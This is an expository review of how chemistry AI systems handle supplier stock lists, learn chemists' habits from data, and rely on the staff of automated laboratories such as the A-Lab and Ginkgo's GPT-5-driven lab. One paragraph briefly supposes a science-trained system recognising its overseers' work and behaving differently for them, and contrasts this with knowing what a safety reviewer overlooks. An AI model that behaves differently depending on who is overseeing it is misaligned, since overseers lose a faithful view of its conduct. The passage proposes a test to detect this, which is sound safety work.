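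In manufacturing, by contrast, Lin and colleagues note that competitive bidding would probably set the price of every starting material. A bid depends on the quantity, the buyer and the other offers, none of which a list price includes. Catalogue prices can also be a poor guide to what a class of ingredient costs. For galidesivir, another of the 12 drugs, two close relatives of one proposed ingredient were on sale at $9.90 and $280 per gram. And if every manufacturer ran the same search with the same exclusions, they might all choose the same substitute and cause a shortage of that ingredient instead. A planner would have to represent the other manufacturers' choices to foresee this.

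### What the stock list hides

Results depend on which list a program uses. Genheden and colleagues tested AiZynthFinder on 100 random compounds with a list of 17.4 million molecules, and it solved 55. When they added building blocks from the supplier Enamine, it solved 10 more. List size is not the only factor. The public version of ASKCOS solved 62 with a list of only 107,000 molecules, although it also drew on a larger collection of reactions.

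Morgunov and Batista (2025) found in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* that the lists in well-known studies range from about 230,000 molecules to 231 million. Some contain only products in stock, while others include huge "make-on-demand" libraries of molecules that a supplier hasn't made yet but believes it can. A program can therefore appear to improve when its developers have only switched to a longer list.

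Morgunov and Batista also checked the starting materials in 10,000 patent routes against a realistic catalogue of about 300,000 products. The catalogue contained only 56 per cent of the distinct starting materials, and only 43 per cent of the routes had all their starting materials in it. A planner that reproduced the patents perfectly would therefore fail the stock check for most of the routes, although the missing materials were not necessarily impossible to buy.

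Old lists cause errors, both by including products that suppliers have withdrawn and by omitting new ones. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) judged availability by a database from 2018, and a supplier's products may change over two years. An omission can lead the planner to add steps to make something that the chemist could buy. AiZynthFinder's suggested route to the antiviral amenamevir closely matched the published one but was shorter, because its stock list included an ingredient that the published route makes.

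The usual benchmarks can't show how often a listed chemical fails to arrive, because they check routes against a list without ordering anything. According to *Retro-fallback* (Tripp et al., 2023), the supplier Enamine claims only that it can make 80 per cent of the molecules in its virtual library. AstraZeneca's chemists design molecules that need about four starting materials on average. If all four came from such a library and failed independently, the chemist would receive the complete set only 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent of the time. Most routes mix these compounds with ordinary stock, so the real figure should be higher.

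Tripp and colleagues replace the yes-or-no list with probabilities. Their program, retro-fallback, looks for a *set* of recipes that maximises the chance that at least one will work. A recipe works if all its reactions succeed and all its ingredients arrive. In simulations on 190 difficult molecules, retro-fallback did better on this measure than two popular search methods. Each method's best recipe was about equally likely to work, so the gain came mainly from better backup recipes.

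This treats the supplier as an exogenous process. The gain may not measure the loss from using a plain list, because the simulations varied the uncertainty about reactions much more than the uncertainty about suppliers. Tripp and colleagues also scored every plan with their own assumed probabilities, much as operations researchers score plans inside the richer model, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how to make such probabilities realistic. In a real laboratory, the loss could be larger or smaller, or the plain list could even do better.

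Wars and export bans are a harder problem because they stop many deliveries at once. For example, two recipes for a medicine might each need one imported ingredient. If each border has a 90 per cent chance of staying open, and each ingredient has a 95 per cent chance of arriving when its border is open, then both ingredients fail to arrive about 10 per cent of the time when they come from the same country. The rate falls to about 2 per cent when they come from different countries whose borders close independently. A planner that wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk of losing both recipes about fivefold.

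Retro-fallback's mathematics allows for such connections, but a planner needs data to use them. AiZynthFinder's default stock lists molecular identifiers without sellers or countries. After an export ban, someone would have to rebuild the list from the suppliers' records, because it doesn't show which entries to delete.

### Price-aware planners and language models

Several recent planners use language models to direct the search, but most still rely on the same kind of list. *Synthelite* (2025) allows its language model to stop once all the molecules are in stock and the route satisfies the user's request. In *Solvent* (2026), the model calls a stock-checking tool and must revise its route if an ingredient is missing. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) tests three language-model planners against one list of 23,081,629 products. *Strategy-first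 synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) uses a list of 39.7 million and AiZynthFinder's rule for deciding when a target is solved.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added prices in *RetroPlanner*. They trained a language model to compare several partial routes at once by whether each reaction is plausible, whether a second model predicts that the ingredients would form the product, and how much the starting materials would cost. They had found that an earlier planner, RetroAgent, often missed better routes. For 64 per cent of the 42 targets it solved in one test, it had already found a route that scored better on these measures than its own but hadn't followed it up.

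On a standard set of 190 targets, RetroPlanner found routes from compounds on the stock list for 92 per cent and RetroAgent for 97 per cent. RetroPlanner's best route scored higher overall than the best published one for 67 per cent of targets, compared with 47 per cent for RetroAgent. The average predicted price was lower for RetroAgent's routes on this set (139 against 168), but lower for RetroPlanner's on a set of 1,000 other molecules (191 against 207).

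These prices come from a trained predictor, not from sellers' quotes. They give RetroPlanner more detail about cost than a yes-or-no list would, but the software still has no representation of a supplier who might run out, give a discount or refuse an order.

With a language model, a planner could now use what the model learned in training about shortages, export rules and sales tactics. The stock-list test doesn't require this information, but a user's request might. For example, if a chemist asked Synthelite to avoid ingredients that only one country produces, the model might rely on its training data, which could be as out of date as any catalogue and harder to correct.

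### Who keeps the list current

People maintain all these lists. ASKCOS administrators can upload products individually or in bulk and add lead times, availability and ordering links. Chemists can read this information while they plan, but the search formula does not include delivery times. The maintainers may also have their own interests. The chemical supplier MilliporeSigma bought Chematica in 2017, and a headline in Chemistry World's *All chematica articles* mentions a plan to integrate the program with the Sigma-Aldrich catalogue. A supplier that owns the planning software can influence which products the software treats as available.

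A company can also make the list more accurate by stocking more starting materials itself. Saigiridharan and colleagues found that AstraZeneca's own stores held, on average, 70 per cent of the starting materials in routes for its chemists' designs. They suggest that the company could shorten delays by stocking the outside materials that its routes use most. The supplier's behaviour matters much less once a material is in stock.

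For a laboratory, a wrong entry usually does little harm. The chemist discovers it when ordering, before starting any reactions, and can delete the entry and search again. Tu and colleagues' first searches for all 75 drugs took about an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, although some found no route. The harm is much greater if the missing ingredient is for the last step and the chemist has already used up the others, or if a manufacturer has built equipment for the route and obtained a regulator's approval for it.

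If the planner had to maintain the supplier list itself, it could learn about late deliveries from past orders by treating each supplier as an exogenous process. It might predict mostly from chemistry which make-on-demand molecules will fail, without modelling the supplier's staff. Asking for quotes is different, because the planner's behaviour can affect the answers. A planner that requested prices from 50 suppliers for every possible recipe, and rarely bought anything, might find that they stopped replying. The chip-equipment suppliers that Terwiesch and colleagues studied reacted similarly, delivering late to buyers who often cancelled orders. The planner would then need a response function, which predicts how suppliers react to its behaviour. To judge whether a seller was advertising products it didn't have in order to attract enquiries, the planner would also need some idea of what the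 seller wanted.

Staff could keep doing most of this work without checking millions of entries. The planner can remove each ingredient of its best recipe from the stock list in turn, search again and measure how much worse the next-best recipe is. If losing an ingredient would add four steps, a buyer should phone the supplier before anyone starts work, but nobody needs to check an ingredient whose loss makes little difference. The planner needs only the stock list to identify which suppliers to call.

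## Chemistry models that pick up the habits of chemists

A stock list contains supplier information that someone deliberately included, but a planner can also learn about people from its training data without anyone intending it. Chemistry models learn from molecules that chemists chose to make and reactions they chose to publish, so the data reflect chemists' habits as well as chemistry. A model may learn both, even if its task never mentions chemists.

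### Recognising chemists by their molecules

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) recall a meeting in which an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and said, "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule." Blevins and Quigley, who founded the drug-discovery company Leash Bio, wanted to know whether software could also identify a chemist from a molecule.

The researchers used ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how strongly molecules act on proteins, and linked each measurement to whoever wrote the paper it came from. They kept the 1,815 authors who had more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules. They converted each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small arrangements of atoms it contains, and trained a classifier to predict the author from the fingerprint. They put molecules that shared a core structure in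 the same set, either training or test, so the classifier couldn't do well just by matching near-identical molecules.

The classifier's first guess was one of the paper's authors for 27 per cent of the test molecules. Its top five guesses included an author for 60 per cent of the molecules, and its top ten did for 68 per cent. Guessing based only on how often each author appears would have been right 0.03 per cent of the time on the first try and 0.15 per cent of the time within five.

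The classifier recognised some chemists much more easily than others. Its first guess was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose group makes large ring-shaped molecules from unusual amino acids, for 75.5 per cent of her test molecules. It could hardly tell other authors' molecules apart from everyone else's. The "chemist" in this experiment is only a name on a paper, and may be a laboratory head or a biologist who designed none of the molecules, so the classifier recognises the output of groups more than the taste of individuals.

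On the field's standard measure of similarity, two molecules by the same author are barely more alike than two by different authors, according to Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, an essay about Leash Bio. Removing test molecules that are too similar to the training set may therefore leave much of the authorship signal in place.

### Predicting activity from authorship

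Blevins and Quigley next trained a model to predict whether a molecule is active against a particular protein. They gave the model only the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities and a code identifying the protein, without the fingerprint. They had roughly 300,000 training examples, and about a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs were active.

Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s*⁺ is the model's score for a randomly chosen active example and *s*⁻ its score for a randomly chosen inactive one, then

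AUROC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻).

In other words, it is the chance that the model ranks the active example higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also reported average precision, which rewards a model for placing active examples near the top of its list. These are the averages over five random splits of the data:

| Information the model received | AUROC | Average precision |
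|---|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Structure and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, structure and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author-based model achieved 97 per cent of the structure-based model's improvement over guessing on AUROC, and 83 per cent on average precision. The AUROC gap of 0.004 is negligible, since each model's score varied by about 0.065 between splits. But both scores are modest, and even the structure-based model ranked the active example above the inactive one in only about 66 of 100 pairs. Blevins and Quigley deliberately chose a simple structure-based model, and a better one might have scored well above the author-based model.

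Authorship could help predict which protein a molecule blocks because laboratories often work on the same proteins for years. If a molecule resembles those made by a group known for blocking a certain protein, one can reasonably guess that it blocks that protein too. Blevins and Quigley compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioners.

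Blevins and Quigley give no score for predicting activity from the protein code alone. The code might predict activity to some extent, because some proteins probably have a larger share of active molecules in the database than others. The low score for the model that uses molecular weight and protein suggests that the code contributes little. However, their appendix describes that model as using only molecular weight, and if so, its score doesn't show how much the code contributes.

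### The chemistry inside the author probabilities

The main objection to this experiment is that the author probabilities come from the molecule's structure. A statement such as "40 per cent likely to be from laboratory A, 15 per cent from B and almost certainly not from C" partly describes the molecule, and 1,815 such probabilities can describe it in detail.

Blevins and Quigley trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict from the author probabilities whether a molecule had a given structural feature. The median AUROC was about 0.9, far higher than the score for predicting activity. So the author-based model still received a great deal of chemical information, even though it had no direct access to the structure. It could have learned that molecules with a certain ring tend to block a certain protein, identifying the ring by which chemists use it.

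The experiment shows that authorship and structure are so closely linked in this database that readers can't tell from a good score which of them a model is using. It therefore doesn't establish that ordinary activity models rely on authorship. Owl Posting's essay overstates the case in describing the model as receiving only the author's name, because the model never received a real name.

A cleaner test would supply the real authors and nothing derived from the structure. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026), which applies the Clever Hans test to five problems in materials science, includes a comparison of this kind. In predicting the colour of light emitted by molecules used in displays, the real author, journal and year worked about as well as those a model had guessed from the chemistry. Both did better than a constant prediction and worse than a model with direct access to the chemistry.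 This suggests that authorship has some predictive value of its own, at least for that problem.

Jablonka's other results were mixed. For solar-cell materials, the task was to identify the most efficient tenth. A model that used only guessed authors, journals and years was right 90.0 per cent of the time, against 89.9 per cent for one that used the material's composition. For the most heat-resistant tenth of a class of porous crystals, the figures were 90.1 and 92.3 per cent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could score 90 per cent by always answering "no". Jablonka's baseline instead guesses at random in the correct proportions, which scores only about 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²). Jablonka acknowledges that the effect shrinks or disappears on some other measures.

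For battery capacity, the bibliographic model did no better than predicting the average every time, even though the materials contained some information about who had reported them and when. A data set can therefore contain traces of its authors that don't help predict the property being studied.

### Testing models on new authors

Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on authors who are absent from the training data, but don't report doing so. Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, had already run such a test for the related task of predicting a reaction's main product. They trained the same kind of model three times on reactions from a large patent collection, with the same amount of training data each time. The model was right 65 per cent of the time when they split the reactions between training and testing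 at random, 58 per cent when they kept each document's reactions together, and 55 per cent when they kept each author's together.

They attribute the drop to how chemists write patents. A single patent may apply one reaction to dozens of similar ingredients. A random split puts some of these examples in the training set and others in the test set, so the model is tested on reactions very similar to ones it trained on.

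The ten-point drop is a poor measure of how much the model relied on authors' habits, because new authors also use ingredients that differ more from those in the training set, which makes the test chemically harder. The model was still right more than half the time, so most of what it had learned also applied to chemists outside the training set.

The same difficulty affects newer tests. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (October 2026) includes a split that tests models on data from a laboratory absent from training. According to the study, the laboratories also differ in their compounds, their experimental conditions and how often they find activity, so the split tests all of these at once. *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) includes the source of every measurement, so researchers can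 keep all the data from an article or patent in either the training set or the test set.

Separating authors between the training and test sets also can't remove habits that the whole profession shares. If nearly every chemist avoids an ingredient, it will be rare in both sets, and the model's poor predictions about it will hardly affect the score. *Rethinking NLP for Chemistry* (Ozer, Gutowski and colleagues) reports that the standard collection of reactions from US patents has an industrial bias and omits many fundamental transformations. Detecting a gap like this requires running experiments that chemists usually don't.

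### Popular ingredients that work no better

A group at Haverford College did this several years earlier. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals that form when chemists heat metal oxides in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing molecule that influences the crystal's structure. Chemists in this field want varied structures, but 70 of the 415 amines in a public database of crystals, or 17 per cent, appear in 79 per cent of the reported structures.

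Some amines might be popular because they are cheaper or better at forming crystals. To test this, Jia and colleagues chose 55 amines, 27 popular and 28 unpopular or absent from the database. Major suppliers sold all of them, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in price. The researchers planned ten experiments for each amine, choosing the acidity and the quantity at random, and completed 548. The students who graded the crystals didn't know which amines were popular.

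Popularity did not predict success. Good crystals formed in at least one experiment for 17 of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the other 28. The small advantage for the less popular amines could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the preference for certain amines came from the chemists rather than the chemistry. The pattern is consistent with chemists copying one another, but the researchers didn't commit to a specific psychological or social cause.

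They then compared two sets of training data for models that predict whether an experiment will produce a good crystal. One set contained 467 experiments that people had chosen, and the other contained 370 random experiments with the same 37 amines. They tested the models on 110 new experiments with 11 other amines. The best model trained on random experiments was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best model trained on human choices.

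Only 41 of the test experiments succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The model trained on human choices was only slightly more accurate. It identified 46 per cent of the successes, compared with 85 per cent for the other model. The two models disagreed about 23 experiments. The model trained on human choices predicted failure in all of them and was wrong 16 times. The students whose notebooks supplied its data had run almost all their experiments at one acidity, taken from the literature, so the model had little information about other acidities.

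The comparison somewhat favours random data because the test experiments were also random. Connor Coley, a chemist at MIT, told Chemistry World that the researchers had arguably traded one form of bias for another, since they still had to decide which values to draw from and how often. They had centred their random choices on values from the literature. Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow doubted that the result would carry over from crystal growth, where conditions vary smoothly, to new types of reaction.

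A follow-up experiment also showed that the human data had some value. The researchers tested reactions that only one of the two models had predicted would succeed. For two amines, both models made such predictions, and 16 out of 20 were correct for the model trained on human choices, compared with 12 for the model trained on random experiments. For six other amines, only the model trained on random experiments made such predictions, and at least one was correct for each amine. Chemists' habits were a good guide only within a small region. Two of the researchers, Schrier and Norquist, later wrote in *After the Paper* that random choice isn't the best way to collect data but "is better than relying on humans."

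### Popular reaction conditions

Someone planning a synthesis also has to choose the conditions for each reaction, such as the solvent. Suppose chemists have run 90 of 100 recorded reactions in solvent A and 10 in solvent B, and both work equally well. A model that always recommends A will match the chemists' choice 90 per cent of the time without containing any information about how well either solvent works.

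In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues found something similar for the Suzuki coupling, a common reaction that uses a palladium catalyst to join two molecular fragments. They collected more than 10,000 published examples and trained neural networks to predict the solvent and the base, another chemical the reaction needs. They then compared the networks with a rule of always choosing the most popular option.

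The best network named the right type of base 81 per cent of the time, and the popularity rule 77 per cent. For solvents, sorted into six broad groups, the network's first guess was right 52 per cent of the time and the rule's 30 per cent. With three guesses, the figures were 81 and 76 per cent. The researchers concluded that the networks offered little beyond popularity. That is a fair summary for bases, but it understates the network's advantage on the first guess for solvents.

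These scores measure agreement with chemists. Another of their tests measured how well models identify the conditions that work better, using 316 pairs of published reactions in which chemists had combined the same ingredients under different conditions and obtained clearly different yields. Three models from earlier studies picked the higher-yielding conditions in 35, 47 and 51 per cent of the pairs, and the popularity rule did so in 44 per cent. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. One model scored 35 per cent although it had been trained on a database that included these reactions.

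Part of the problem is that chemists mostly publish successes. ChemistryViews' *Conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura Coupling Optimized with Machine Learning* names missing negative results as an obstacle, and describes how members of the same team went on to search for better conditions in a closed loop, with new experiments guiding the next choice. Yields that chemists do report for another common reaction, the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, lean towards the high end in both patents and papers, according to *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?*

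A model of popular conditions can still be useful. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained one on AstraZeneca's laboratory notebooks. About 90 per cent of the time, its top three suggestions included the conditions the chemists had used. A popular solvent is probably in the storeroom, and the staff probably know how to handle it. For the 100-kilogram batch, that may matter more than a slightly better yield. But the model would still favour the same conditions at a plant with a different storeroom, whereas a user can update a stock list. The model also needs regular retraining because AstraZeneca's chemists change what they use.

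### What the data contain and what the task needs

Whether a molecule blocks a protein doesn't depend on who made it, so predicting this doesn't require information about chemists. Such information in the data still raises a model's score when the test comes from the same literature as the training data, because the same people chose both. It doesn't help the model predict the result of an experiment those people wouldn't have run, and can make the prediction worse.

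Some scientific tasks do depend on people. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) describes models that predict which discoveries scientists will make next. These predictions improved by up to 400 per cent when the models included information about where the experts were, and improved most in areas with little published research. A planner would need such information to patent a material before its competitors, but not to find out whether the material conducts electricity.

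Companies can avoid chemists' habits by generating their own data. Leash Bio does this, so its founders have a commercial interest in the problem. Leash joins chemical building blocks in millions of combinations and tests them all at once. Owl Posting describes a comparison between Hermes, a small model trained only on Leash's data, and Boltz-2, a leading model trained on public data. Hermes scored higher on Leash's own molecules (0.761 to 0.577), and Boltz-2 scored higher on a public set (0.755 to 0.703). Each model did better than the other on the kind of data it was trained on, although Leash had excluded the building blocks of its test molecules from Hermes's training.

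Machine-made data have their own patterns, however. In 2024 Leash released results for 133 million molecules and three proteins, and invited anyone to predict which molecules would bind. When the test molecules came from a library with different building blocks and a different core, even the winning entry did about as well as chance. Removing chemists' habits from the data wasn't enough to produce a model that could predict binding in unfamiliar kinds of molecules. Owl Posting argues that a model that relies on familiar patterns may still be adequate for a team developing a close relative of an existing drug.

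### A trace without beliefs or goals

Blevins and Quigley write that models can predict activity by inferring chemists' goals, but their experiments don't show that the models represent goals. The author classifier links structural features to authors' names, and the activity model links the resulting probabilities to proteins. Neither model needs to represent that anyone wanted to block a protein. A model of a chemist's goals should predict what the chemist would do after a failed trial, or if a competitor patented the best compounds, but nobody tested these models on such questions.

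The habits these models pick up are a statistical trace of groups of people, which nobody chose to supply. Of the four kinds of representation, this trace is closest to an exogenous process, since it describes what chemists tend to do and assumes they don't react to the planner. The experiments with amines give a rough idea of its value. A model trained without the chemists' choices was ten percentage points more accurate, so the cost of abstraction was negative on that test.

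Because of the trace, STEM AI, the proposal to train a system on science alone, would still give the system some information about people. That information is about which molecules a group tends to make, which is very different from knowing what a safety reviewer will overlook. It could matter if the system's overseers are chemists whose work is in the data, because a system that recognises whose molecule it has received could behave differently for different groups without representing anything about their beliefs. Developers could check for this by submitting the same request with molecules in the style of several laboratories and comparing the answers.

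## Automated laboratories and the staff who run them

In an automated laboratory, robots do much of the mixing, heating and measuring, while people prepare the materials and load and repair the machines. The planner, which is the software that chooses the experiments, usually has very little information about these people, so such laboratories show how much a planner can do without that information.

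### The closed loop

Laboratories that choose their own experiments, which researchers call self-driving laboratories, work in a closed loop. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. Represent what the system knows, for example as a model that predicts the yield of a mixture from its ingredients.
2. Choose the next experiment.
3. Translate it into instructions for the machines.
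4. Run it.
5. Measure and analyse the result.
6. Update the model and start again.

Staff can affect the results without appearing in the model. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60 and the laboratory measures 40. The planner lowers its estimate for that mixture and similar ones. It makes the same correction whether the mixture was poor or a technician loaded the wrong bottle, unless the data distinguishes the two.

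### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, built by a group at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it plans. The lab starts with up to five recipes for each target material. One machine-learning model chooses ingredients by analogy with similar materials in 33,343 published procedures, and another suggests a temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software uses the pattern to estimate how much of the sample is the target. If the estimate is more than half, the planner moves on to another target.

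Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 works out which pairs of substances reacted along the way and looks for ingredients that avoid the unhelpful reactions. It also saves experiments. If two recipes form the same intermediate products at a low temperature, it tests only one of them at higher temperatures, on the assumption that both would end the same way. One target had 18 sets of ingredients and four temperatures, or 72 possible experiments. ARROWS3 already had a record of one ingredient turning into another when heated, which reduced the number to 48, and it soon found that all the remaining sets followed one of two reaction paths.

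The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days and, by the corrected count, made 36 of its 57 targets. Thirty of the 36 came from the recipes based on published procedures, so most of the planner's successes depended on which experiments earlier chemists had chosen to run and report. ARROWS3 improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce.

The original paper claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined these and two more that the A-Lab's staff had made by hand, and concluded that none was new. Their main objection concerned disorder. The A-Lab's targets were predicted crystals in which each element has its own positions. In a real crystal, two metals may share the same positions at random, and the result is often a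 known material. X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish the ordered crystal from the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials, and that automated analysis of diffraction patterns wasn't yet reliable.

The A-Lab's researchers published a correction in January 2026, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *Author Correction* that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

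The correction doesn't fully settle the dispute, because the two groups count differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues might call the same powder a known material. Two later reviews take a middle position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats the A-Lab as evidence that its parts work together, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that the lab can run a synthesis campaign automatically but relies on the correction for what the lab made. The more modest claim that the lab can run a campaign is enough for studying how its planner dealt with staff.

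### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had planned experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The goal was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 mixtures, along with controls. The laboratory ran the plates and returned the yields, and GPT-5 then designed the next round.

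The two organisations agree on the main result. The joint paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), reports a cost of $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698, after six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the same percentage and number of rounds. Both sources give a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, but the joint paper elsewhere attributes 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the six rounds, and its figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. Follow-up tests might account for some of the difference.

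The record cost comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, where the previous best mixture had produced roughly 0.25. Another of GPT-5's mixtures cost $430 per gram in tubes and produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates. Smith and colleagues, all current or former employees of the two companies, attribute the gap between tubes and plates mainly to oxygen. They optimised the process for a single protein.

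### What the staff did and what the planners received

| Work | A-Lab | GPT-5 at Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Staff chose targets whose ingredients were easy to obtain | Staff set the goal and listed the permitted ingredients |
| Preparing and loading | Staff loaded powders and containers, and cleaned sample holders | Staff prepared the cell extract, DNA and stock solutions, and loaded them |
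| Dealing with faults | Staff repaired stations and removed broken samples | Staff monitored the laboratory remotely and reformulated solutions |
| Approving plans | The planner could submit recipes directly | Software checked every design, and in some rounds a scoring system chose among them |
| Checking results | Staff re-analysed the X-ray patterns afterwards | Staff repeated the best reactions by hand |
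| What the planner received | The estimated contents of each sample | Yields and, from the fourth round, handling errors, batch numbers and actual reaction times |

A-Lab staff also had to deal with regular faults. Szymanski and colleagues report an average fault rate of 3.9 per cent across 2,455 samples over a year and a half, mostly from mechanical problems such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. A fault pauses the affected task until a person intervenes, while the other stations carry on. If each of the A-Lab's five kinds of task has a 3.9 per cent fault rate, 353 samples would produce about 69 faults, or four a day. If the rate is per sample, there would be about 14, or fewer than one a day. Either way, the repairs would appear to the planner only as delays.

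The lab made slightly fewer targets because its planner, ARROWS3, couldn't request a second grinding or a higher temperature than its models had suggested. Staff reground five of the failed targets by hand and heated six others to higher temperatures, and each method produced one more target. Letting the planner request regrinding might therefore have gained one target in 57. The planner would have needed to represent that a technician could regrind samples, but nothing about the technician's beliefs or wishes.

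The staff's later re-analysis of the patterns didn't reach the planner either. The software had reported success for the four inconclusive compounds, so the planner presumably stopped looking for better recipes. If an expert had checked each reported success at the time, the planner could have used the expert's verdict like any other measurement and kept trying.

According to the paper's list of contributions, eight people at Ginkgo handled loading and unloading, eight prepared cell extract, five prepared stock solutions and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as "primarily limited" to preparing and loading materials. That is accurate for running each plate, but staff also wrote all the robots' instructions and improved the extract and the DNA between rounds. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent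 handling as one of the work's limitations.

The only supervisor who reviewed GPT-5's designs in the first three rounds was a second language model, instructed to act as a principal investigator. It criticised each design and gave it a score. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and the cost kept falling in the next two rounds, which used no scoring. In the last round, the researchers graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by experts. None of this shows that anticipating a reviewer's opinion helped GPT-5 find cheaper mixtures.

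### How the interface leaves staff out

A planner can ignore all this work because an interface separates it from the laboratory. The interface at Ginkgo had three main parts. The first was a format for permitted experiments, which fixed the plate layout, the controls and the number of copies. The second was an automatic validity check that compared each design with the ingredients in the inventory and the volumes the machines could dispense. OpenAI says the check was meant to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't run on the robots. Many designs failed this check or might have, so the researchers generated twice as many as they needed. The third part was an intended reaction time of 20 hours.

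Each part represents staff as a fixed constraint. If an ingredient is in the inventory, the planner can assume that someone has prepared it correctly and will load it. Smith and colleagues chose this format rather than asking GPT-5 to write instructions for the robots because they wanted it to concentrate on the biology.

Other laboratories use similar interfaces. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), a language-model agent turns a scientist's request into a validated sequence of tasks based on the available devices, what they can do and the laboratory's constraints. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026) describes a scheduler that uses known or estimated task durations, task order and equipment capacity, such as the six places in a centrifuge. A laboratory could add a technician to such a schedule as another piece of equipment, with a capacity of one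 and fixed working hours.

People have to build these interfaces and keep them accurate. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), AI agents acted as principal investigator, manager and experimentalist in a physics laboratory, but human researchers assembled the apparatus, wrote the description of what it could do, and configured a safety agent with limits on voltage and power. Bai, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) that existing automated laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for, and that adapting them takes extensive manual engineering. Their system designs and configures its setup from a scientific goal, and they tested it on a real synthesis of quantum dots. Systems like this could take over much of the engineers' work, though someone would still have to supply the materials.

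### Where the interface failed

The inventory list at Ginkgo left out useful ingredients. In its notebook entries after the early rounds, GPT-5 kept suggesting so many unlisted ingredients that the researchers asked it to rank them. They bought the ones they could find and added them to the list, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested weren't commercially available. Because the staff updated the list themselves, GPT-5 could treat it as a fixed constraint and didn't need to learn how they found suppliers.

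A second problem was that the machines didn't always dispense what the design specified. In the first round, GPT-5 detected this from the yields alone, because supposedly identical wells had a standard deviation of more than 40 per cent of the mean. Fixing it required people who could examine the liquids. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some that the machines dispensed inaccurately and changed others that tended to form solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17 per cent.

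The reaction time also varied. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. GPT-5 didn't receive the actual times until the fourth round, so in the first three rounds it could have mistaken an effect of crowding for an effect of the ingredients. If other customers caused the crowding, the planner could treat the delay as an exogenous process. But if GPT-5's own plates contributed to it, larger rounds would have meant longer delays, and an accurate model would need a response function relating the delay to the size of the round.

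Two flawed designs out of 480 also passed the validity check. In one, GPT-5 tried to change a required volume to make room for other ingredients, which overfilled the wells. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, so no protein formed. A technician preparing this plate by hand might well have asked whether it was a mistake. Automating the work removed that informal check, which nobody had written into the interface, and the robots ran the plate.

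At the A-Lab, about 0.5 per cent of samples were lost to broken crucibles. The workflow software pauses the affected tasks until the staff member who removes the sample reports the loss, so the loss gets recorded. A repair that doesn't require a report could go unrecorded. Published examples are hard to find, probably because such repairs leave little evidence.

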